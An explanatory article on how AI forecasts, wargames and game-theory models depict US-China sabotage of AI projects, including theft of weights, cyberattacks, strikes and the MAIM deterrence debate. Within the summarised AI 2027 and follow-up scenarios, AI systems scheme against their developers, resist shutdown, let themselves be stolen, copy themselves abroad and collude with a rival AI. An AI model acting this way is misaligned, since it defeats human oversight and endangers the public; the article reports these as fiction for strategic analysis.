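# How scenario forecasts and wargames depict sabotage between leading AI powers

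## What counts as sabotage, and how scenarios and exercises study it

Sabotage between AI powers is a deliberate act by one state, covert or open, to slow, corrupt or destroy another state's artificial intelligence project. Forecasters, think tanks and game designers have written about it extensively since 2024, mostly as a conflict between the United States and China. *AI 2027*, a dated story of the near future published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, includes one example. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence copies the most advanced American model, and the US President authorises cyberattacks in response on DeepCent, the fictional company that leads Chinese AI. By then China has moved 40% of its AI computing to one guarded site and cut the site's outside network connections. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, and both governments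 reposition military forces around Taiwan.

A state might want to slow a rival because it expects the rival's AI to shift the balance of power. The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports the claim that a country that alone possessed such AI might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could use every kind of power to secure the outcomes it wants and hold that position indefinitely. A government that believed this would have a reason to act before its rival built such AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could lead states to start wars, either to stop a rival from gaining these advantages or to secure them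 for themselves.

Building AGI might not give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a looser definition of AGI (human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks) and finds that building it would not automatically bring dominance. The state would still have to apply the technology to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the leader can accept, which is technically demanding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, without trying to restrict its pace. A government could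 still order an attack if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to a decisive advantage.

### What an AI project has to lose

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. In *AI 2027* the stolen weights fill about three terabytes. Running or training a model also takes compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. A project's third asset is its algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models. Many are short enough for an employee to explain in conversation.

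Writers on this subject often measure a project's speed by its research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier in *AI 2027* accounts for the time that experiments take, so it does not simply measure how fast the AI systems think or write code. It covers only improvements in algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of current progress, with the other half coming from more compute. When the multiplier reaches 10 in the story, *AI 2027* therefore puts the overall speed-up of AI progress at about 5.

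The slowdown rate is the percentage by which sabotage lowers the multiplier. If a project has a multiplier of 10, a slowdown rate of 20% lowers it to 8. Work that would have taken 30 days now takes 37.5, so the delay gained, meaning how much later the rival reaches a given capability, is 7.5 days. If the attack instead halted the project completely for 30 days, the attacker would gain 30 calendar days, and the victim would lose 300 days' worth of research at the human pace. How large a delay sounds therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in calendar days or in days of human-pace research.

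### Theft, cyber sabotage and strikes

Theft means taking a rival's weights or algorithmic secrets in order to catch up. The victim keeps its model, chips and methods but loses some or all of its lead. Tightening security afterwards cannot restore that lead, but training a better model can, because the thief needs compute and skill to improve the stolen copy. Theft of weights is easier to notice because it moves several terabytes out of a data centre, whereas a spy can pass on an algorithmic secret without touching a computer. American writers fear theft by China, but CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

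Covert cyber sabotage is an intrusion whose effects are meant to look like an ordinary fault. An intruder might alter training data, plant an error in the training code or make some chips occasionally return wrong results. Training runs also fail without sabotage, which makes an attack harder to recognize. The victim loses the time and compute used on spoiled work, and perhaps some confidence in its own results. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the victim can usually recover by returning to the last sound one. The damage therefore grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed. If an intruder corrupts a run on day 30 and engineers find the problem on day 80, they lose 50 days of training plus the time they spent searching.

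In an open cyberattack, the attacker might shut down servers, erase stored models or lock out staff without trying to make the damage look like an accident. The victim knows at once that it has been attacked, though perhaps not by whom. It loses the use of its systems and any data it has not backed up. The chips survive unless the attacker also damages power or cooling equipment, so recovery mainly means restoring files and securing the network. Both kinds of cyber operation require access to the victim's systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the race, questions how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be and suggests that AI-driven advances in surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible.

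A kinetic strike is a physical attack, such as a missile strike on a data centre or its power supply. It destroys compute, but weights and algorithmic secrets survive wherever the victim has copies, which are easy to keep. Recovery is the slowest of the four because the victim must replace buildings, electrical equipment and, above all, chips. It is slower still for a country that cannot buy chips freely. In *AI 2027*, China relies on smuggled, older and domestically made chips, so a strike on its main site would be harder to recover from than a comparable strike on an American one. The loss also depends on how much of the country's compute is in one place. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this will matter less over time, because more efficient algorithms and hardware, along with training spread over many locations, will eventually let developers advance the frontier without big data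 centres.

### Four ways of studying an attack that has not happened

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how events might unfold, written to be plausible in detail, and its authors choose every event. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful branch. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending, and they drew on comments from more than 100 people. The method is good at exposing gaps, because an author who has to explain how the thieves get the file out of the building will notice if there is no way to do it. It cannot show how often such a theft would succeed, because the story contains one theft and the authors decided how it went. They also consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the retaliation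 against DeepCent happens in 2027.

In a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of decision-makers in an invented crisis, discuss what to do and announce their moves, and a facilitator decides which moves succeed. The purpose is often training or planning, as in the exercises described by Rich Girven of the research institute RAND, which aim for "not prediction but preparedness". The choices that people who know the subject make under pressure are useful evidence, but how useful depends on who is playing. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise about a cyber campaign during a Taiwan crisis, members of the US Congress played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent's moves reflect that training material, and Chinese officials might choose differently.

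Practitioners writing in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence, reviewed wargames presented as analytic and found that most had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for errors and biases, or run enough control games. They write that wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, because resources are limited. Exercises and scenarios are also not always independent evidence. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, so if the story resembles what players tend to do, that resemblance may not be independent support for it.

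A scored game replaces some of the facilitator's judgement with rules. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the United States, China and technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version in which dice rolls determined whether research succeeded, with one die for each unit of "talent" a player assigned to a project. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, introduces a version in which each team takes two actions a round, which can include hacking a rival or taking military action. The game master rolls six-sided dice, and a five or a six is a success.

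Suppose the American team decides to hack a Chinese laboratory, and the game master rolls a die that comes up five, so the attack succeeds. The team's decision is evidence that these players thought an attack was worth trying in that situation. The success, however, depends on odds the designers chose. They let the attack succeed on a five or six, which gave it one chance in three, and requiring a six would have cut that to one in six. If the attacker rolls more dice and needs only one success, the chance rises to 56% with two dice and 70% with three, but the extra dice add no knowledge of computer security. Even over a hundred games, the success rate would reflect the designers' assumption, not how well the laboratory's defences would hold.

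Even the decision to attack depends partly on the game's rules. A team in Intelligence Rising can win by raising its cyber power, or one of three other kinds of power, three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), an account of the game by people who ran it, notes that states in the game often try to accumulate soft, hard or cyber power because these are ways to win. Real governments can't win by scoring points. But everyone in the game loses if global stability falls to zero, which gives players a reason for caution that real leaders would share.

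A formal model has no players. Its author writes down the options open to each side and the payoff from each combination, then works out what a side that wants the highest payoff would do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation by both produces the most economic growth, yet mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, the outcome from which neither side gains by changing course alone. Some invented payoffs, with higher numbers better, show how this can happen:

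| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US sabotages** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If China attacks, the United States gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by attacking in either case, and China faces the same choice, so both attack and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. If a side that attacks alone expects retaliation that would lower its payoff by 2 points, it gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is then also an equilibrium, although a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

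The result therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about retaliation. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each increases the instability. In textbook versions of the dilemma, by contrast, repeated play usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. Root's model suggests that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation, whether from misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

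### The disagreement about what sabotage would do

One view is that theft can succeed while sabotage only slows the rival and the race continues, as in *AI 2027*. A second view, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states will deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines this claim. A third view is that sabotage leads to a wider conflict. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become too secure for cyberattacks, missiles will be the only threat left, which would bring a risk of nuclear escalation.

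These views differ on attribution, the delay gained and escalation. Attribution means establishing that an attack took place and who carried it out. Deterrence depends heavily on it, since sabotage doesn't warn a government that mistakes it for a software fault. An attacker who only wants to gain time may prefer that the victim never finds out. The delay has to be long enough to be worth the risk, and for MAIM it also has to be long enough that the threat of it deters a government from racing in the first place. Escalation is a response more violent or wider in scope than the act that provoked it. It can also follow from mistaken attribution, as when a government blames a rival for a hardware failure and strikes back.

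## AI 2027 and similar scenarios: theft succeeds, sabotage only slows the rival

In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model and cuts the American lead from six months to two, while American sabotage never stops the Chinese project. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI and names its models Agent-0 to Agent-5. The story has two endings, which diverge in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should slow down.

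### China steals Agent-2

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader responds by starting to nationalise AI research. Chinese companies begin to share methods, data and chips in a group that DeepCent leads. The government sets up a guarded zone for DeepCent at Tianwan, the site of the world's largest nuclear power plant, and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips there. Some officials want to go further and blockade or invade Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips.

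Chinese intelligence already collects algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain and now prepares to steal a model's weights. It expects only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 immediately, which would raise the country's research speed by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. They decide to wait. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress.

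In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government in February. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability, because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President only adds security requirements to the company's contract with the Department of Defense. China steals Agent-2's weights before the requirements can help. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places. China's success in the story therefore depends on years of espionage as well as hacking skill.

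The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they achieve little because the Tianwan zone, which now holds 40% of China's AI compute, isolates its teams from one another and from outside networks. Both governments move forces around Taiwan but don't use them. DeepCent concentrates on running Agent-2 efficiently on its mixed stock of chips, and Agent-2 speeds up this work. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as well as American companies use theirs.

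The Tianwan zone explains only part of the American failure. In February, the other 60% of China's compute is outside the zone, and DeepCent is using some of it. AI 2027 does not explain why American hackers, who can use Agent-2, do no serious damage there. By August, China keeps its less secure sites out of the national project because it fears American cyberattacks, a fear the narrator considers justified.

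### From retaliation to plans for a missile strike

China cannot easily repeat the theft. By May, OpenBrain has closed many of the fast connections between its data centres and the outside, so copying its newest model would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident that they would notice preparations for another theft. One spy continues to pass algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, when the US government starts wiretapping employees and catches him or her. By then, DeepCent has learned how OpenBrain designed Agent-3 and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4, but DeepCent has to train its own versions.

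Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story by one of its co-authors, estimates how fast each side does research before and after the theft. These research progress multipliers assume the ending in which OpenBrain does not slow down:

| | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's speed as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
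| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Two months after the theft, DeepCent does research 80% as fast as OpenBrain, but by the end of the year it is only 20% as fast. DeepCent improves its copy of Agent-2 while OpenBrain builds several better models. *AI 2027* attributes the widening gap mainly to compute, which stealing weights does not provide. In August, China has 10% of the world's supply and American companies together have 70%.

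The theft also looks more successful in calendar time than in research progress. DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027. But OpenBrain's research multiplier is about 1.5 in 2026, so the six-month gap represents roughly nine months of research at the human pace. The multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so the two-month gap represents 20 to 50 months, which puts China further behind in research than it was in 2026.

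In August, both governments consider stronger measures. The White House draws up a plan to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. As a last resort, it asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic strikes on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, the doves suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also proposes arms control, but American diplomats do not take up the offer. Neither side carries out its plans for an attack.

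Sabotage comes up again in October, when OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company and want to stop using it. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause would give up the American lead unless the government could negotiate a treaty quickly or sabotage DeepCent, which would probably require kinetic strikes. Both options "seem extreme and unlikely". A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

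In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain stays ahead, but its AI systems and China's eventually make a secret deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. Effective sabotage might have made a pause more acceptable, because OpenBrain could have spent time on safety without losing its lead. The February cyberattacks failed, so the committee does not believe it has that choice.

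Scott Alexander, another co-author, describes a reason for China to attack that the story doesn't use. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he imagines Russia learning that America will have nuclear weapons next year while Russia has none. Russia could surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. A country three months behind in a race to superintelligence might face a similar choice, and Alexander mentions possible strikes on American data centres. The danger could also persuade both sides to make a deal.

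China is in almost exactly this position in the race ending. In November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader understands that American AI could soon make it easy to overthrow the Chinese government. He offers large concessions for a pause, the U.S. President refuses, and China does not strike. A real government might show the same restraint, especially if it doubted that a strike would work. But sabotage remains a minor part of the race only because China holds back, and Alexander's argument gives a reason to doubt that it would.

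### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The President responds by using emergency economic powers to combine the compute of the leading American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises to 50%, as in the August plan, and is now five times DeepCent's.

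By December 2027, both projects have very strong security and the two countries are in what the story calls a "cyberwarfare deadlock". They continue to attack each other with partial success. American attacks and DeepCent's precautions against them, such as repeatedly testing its training data for tampering, slow DeepCent by about 25%. OpenBrain also loses time to Chinese attacks and its own precautions, but less.

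China fears that it will never overcome the American advantage in compute. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the governments agree on nothing. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has 150. American sabotage now slows China by 40%. If the figure of 150 already includes that effect, DeepCent would have reached 250 without the sabotage and been ahead, although the story attributes OpenBrain's lead mainly to compute.

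The two countries sign a treaty in July 2028 that their AI systems negotiated. DeepCent's model tells the American model that it doesn't care about China and agrees to betray the Chinese government in return for resources in space. In 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and the government falls. This sabotage does China far more harm than any American cyberattack in the story.

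Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point in October and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The treaty is therefore part of a route to a better outcome, and they do not present it as the most likely result of sabotage.

### Why the forecast makes theft easier than sabotage

Dean's explanation starts with RAND's security levels, which rank defences by the strongest attacker they can withstand. At level 2, a company can withstand low-priority attacks by professional hackers with a budget of up to $10,000. At level 3, it can withstand criminal syndicates and insiders with up to $1 million. At level 4, it can withstand routine operations by state agencies that use about 100 people and $10 million. At level 5, it can withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable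 states, which might spend $1 billion and employ 1,000 people over several years.

Dean applies these levels to model weights. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing its best weights within two months. The table gives Dean's estimates and the number of insiders at each company who pass secrets to the other side, willingly or under pressure.

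| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain: security level** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **DeepCent: security level** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **OpenBrain: leaking insiders** | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **DeepCent: leaking insiders** | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In AI 2027, China can mount a level 5 operation in February 2027, when OpenBrain has reached only level 3, which makes a successful theft believable. But the levels do not explain why American sabotage fails in the same month, because DeepCent is also at level 3 in December 2026, with an unrounded score of 3.4 to OpenBrain's 3.3. The scale is also only a rough guide to whether a company could keep running under attack, because it measures protection against theft.

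Insiders account for more of the difference. Dean expects about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to important recent secrets at the end of 2026, and 1% of them, or about 20, to be leaking. For DeepCent, Dean estimates 400 such employees and three leaks. Dean's starting estimate for the share of insiders who leak at American companies is 0.5%, roughly the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. After the theft, AI systems take over more of the research and OpenBrain can restrict access to a few hundred people.

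China also protects itself earlier than the United States because it expects American cyberattacks. From mid-2026 it gathers its compute and researchers in one closed zone, while American data centres and employees remain spread out. In 2025 American companies still gain more from letting many researchers work with the weights than they expect to lose through theft, so most of them begin to restrict access only when their models can speed up AI research considerably.

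Another difference is that a thief has to succeed only once, while a saboteur also has to keep the victim from repairing the damage. The February theft succeeds even though OpenBrain detects it, but a cyberattack that DeepCent detected and reversed within a day would gain the United States almost nothing. This would be true even if the two companies had equally good security.

Dean also estimates how much more easily algorithmic secrets leak than weights. One kilobyte of text could hold a tenth of a month's most valuable findings, while stealing weights would require copying about two terabytes a month. Dean puts the difference at around a million times, but these figures differ by a factor of about two billion. A rival company can also obtain secrets by hiring the people who know them. But secrets are of little use without a strong project to apply them. In the story, Russian spies regularly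 steal secrets from American companies and gain little.

Dean also cites a poll from a November 2024 workshop on AI security in Berkeley, where 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier model weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. Fifteen doubted that the US government could bring a frontier project to level 5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority with a budget of more than $100 billion. Dean assumes that moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months.

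The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may have been more worried about theft than other specialists. Their answer is still reasonable support for the general claim that theft is likely, but it is weaker support for the events in the story, because a theft by any state from any frontier American company before 2030 would make the statement true. Participants did not have to believe that China would be the thief, that it would succeed by February 2027 or that it would have enough chips to benefit.

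In a smaller poll in January 2025, ten participants estimated a 51% chance that at least one of 200 top researchers in an American government project would be a spy or coerced, even if the government selected staff to avoid this. For a Chinese project, they estimated 32%. Infiltrating the Chinese project therefore looks harder, but the chance is still substantial, and cutting a site off from the internet does not remove a spy who works there. The polls support the successful Chinese theft better than they support the failed American retaliation.

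### A later scenario with a second theft and a drone strike

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, changes two conditions of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. Steven Veld, who wrote the new scenario with help from Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, kept the 2027 dates so that readers could see the effect of the changes.

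China steals Agent-2 in this version too, and OpenBrain again finds out. In October 2027 China also steals Agent-4. OpenBrain has improved its security since February, but Agent-4 does much of the security work and lets the theft succeed, so nobody at the company notices. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down and wants access to Chinese compute. By early November, China is ahead of the United States for the first time.

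The stolen model also endangers the thief. DeepCent's managers suspect an American trick and tell their own AI system, Deep-1, to study Agent-4 with caution, but the two systems secretly join forces. Chinese officials later freeze Agent-4 because it might sabotage DeepCent, but it has already copied itself to computers in other countries. In the original story, DeepCent benefits from running the stolen Agent-2. Veld's version adds a risk that a government would have to consider before using a rival's model, since it could not be sure what the model would do.

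Agent-4 then makes its weights public, and more than a dozen governments start using it, including Russia's, Iran's and India's. Some launch cyberattacks to slow American AI. The United States attacks them in return, but Agent-4 helps them repair the damage quickly. On 4 December 2027, Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the strike defensive and threatens more unless the United States halts its AI progress. Russia and China warn that they might respond to further progress with nuclear weapons.

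The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. By the end of the month, the main powers have signed a treaty that initially shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The strike therefore contributes to a far longer delay than losing one data centre could have caused. The conditions are unusual, however, because two AI systems have been encouraging the conflict in the hope of seizing power, and they offer a settlement when they see that the United States will not escalate.

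Kokotajlo commented that the upheaval followed by a treaty felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He also thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or the result might have been a third world war. The scenario borrows much of its plot from *AI 2027* and the same group helped shape it, so it is not independent support for that forecast. It is more useful for showing how much changing a few assumptions affects the outcome.

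### Theft and copying in 2025 and 2026

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an earlier essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, gave a shorter deadline for the loss of secrets. Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories would develop the key algorithmic breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to China. That period ended in June 2026. Public evidence cannot settle whether he was right, because successful spies have good reason to keep quiet and a company may never learn what it lost.

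In the clearest public case of AI espionage, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while pursuing work with Chinese technology companies. The case supports Dean's concern about insiders, since Ding had legitimate access to the company's systems, but he did not take the weights of a frontier model.

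Security has improved in the direction Dean expected. In December 2024, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about security level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. The main step up to level 3 was restricting fast connections out of data centres, which Dean expected companies to do in 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It did not design these measures to stop a state-sponsored operation aimed specifically at the company, so the kind of theft that happens in *AI 2027* remains possible.

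Chinese companies have also found a way to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

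Distillation is much easier than the theft in *AI 2027* because it needs no spy and no access to a data centre. But it delivers less, since the copier still has to supply a base model and the compute to train it, and the result imitates the original only in the areas that the copier's questions covered. It also works only on models that outsiders can use. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 inside the company, so DeepCent could not have distilled it. If real companies kept their best models private for long, China would have a stronger reason to steal weights.

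Chinese companies have eased their shortage of compute by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which avoids importing the hardware. In AI 2027, DeepCent has no such source. But rented chips are outside any guarded zone in China, and their owner can cut off access if its government tells it to. The United States could slow a Chinese project that relied on them more easily than it slows DeepCent, possibly without sabotage.

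The record so far supports the expectation that Chinese companies will obtain American AI methods and abilities by several routes. It offers less support for the idea that a single theft of weights will be decisive. Governments and companies usually try easier routes first, and these have already given Chinese developers some of what stolen weights would provide. AI 2027 also sets its theft in February 2027, so events up to December 2026 cannot refute it.

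### How the authors have changed their dates

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that when the group began writing, the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late. That median had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's own median for an AI system that could do all of a top company's coding was 2030. The year 2027 was never the group's average expectation, but they still considered it one of the most likely single years.

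In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues changed their dates again, adding a note that pushed their median back by 1.5 years. AI Futures Project published further updates in December 2025, April 2026 and August 2026. The April update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", so not every revision has been towards a later date. In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan for a slowdown, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

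A later date would make theft harder only if companies and governments used the extra time to strengthen security in advance. In Dean's forecast, companies improve their security when their models become valuable enough to justify the cost, and the government steps in after a theft. If the models arrive three years later and everyone waits for the same signals, thieves will face much the same defences and will have had three more years to recruit insiders.

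The speed of progress after that point matters more. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from an AI system that can do all its coding to superintelligence in nine months. Moving from level 3 to level 5 security takes about 12 months, so OpenBrain cannot finish in time if it starts when the coding system arrives. Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower, which would stretch the nine months to almost four years. OpenBrain could then complete its security improvements early in that period, and DeepCent would have to compete for years using an increasingly obsolete stolen model. American saboteurs would also have years, rather than months, to find a way into the Chinese project.

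## The argument that the threat of sabotage would restrain both powers

In *AI 2027*, sabotage never stops China's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect sabotage to be so effective that neither the United States nor China could count on finishing a race to superintelligence, so both would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation that a nuclear attack would bring devastating nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

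### Why each country could stop the other

The argument starts from a dilemma that the Center for AI Safety describes in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in AI Safety Newsletter. A state that built a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and everyone's if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project however competent its builders are. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

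The threat of sabotage is meant mainly to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. The first country to manage this might turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one and then develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might also lose control of the resulting systems, because people would supervise very little of the work.

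A project on this scale is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so a well-resourced state can find out what the laboratories are doing. They think the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

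Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. A government would start with espionage, to learn what to target. It could then try covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that achieved too little, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant through their computer networks. The next step would be kinetic strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, a government could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

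The victim could bury its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would add years to construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. The rival could also interfere during those years. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 supports the claim that data centres above ground are exposed. But those sites were close to Iran, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

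A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to disable a rival's dangerous project before it is finished, so the rival gives up because it expects to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison poses a problem for their argument, because Iran continued its programme through years of sabotage and threats.

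Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise by default, but want governments to make it more stable. Each side would tell the other which activities it considers threatening and how it would respond, so that an attack would not be a surprise. Developers would build data centres away from cities, and governments would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Inspections, some carried out with AI, would gradually replace spying. They say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not calling for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could agree on something easier to verify.

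### Where the argument could break

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reduces the argument to three claims. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. China will therefore attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney casts China as the attacker for simplicity and notes that Russia might have a stronger motive, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

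The argument could support two conclusions, which some of the debate has confused. The first is a prediction that Chinese threats or attacks will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that people try to get both countries to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely path. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation because they think the resulting danger of nuclear war is too great.

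Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued in an earlier critique that China might not expect to lose its power at all, because the danger depends on the size of the gap and China would probably be safe if it stayed only a few months behind throughout. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion could widen a small gap very quickly, much as OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows in late 2027 in *AI 2027*. Even then, Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, since China could isolate its command systems from outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive.

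China's leaders would act only if they feared such an outcome, whether or not the fear was correct. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could notice the danger too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. This is a good reason to expect that China would have the means to attack, but a much weaker reason to expect that its leaders would order an attack because of a forecast about AI.

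A frightened China might still decide against sabotage. It could instead steal American models to stay close enough to avoid domination, although its shortage of compute would limit what it could do with them. It would also have to consider American retaliation. Delaney observes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. The United States could therefore mistake a conventional strike on one of its data centres for the start of a nuclear attack. This makes such a strike much more dangerous for China than its place below nuclear weapons on the escalation ladder suggests.

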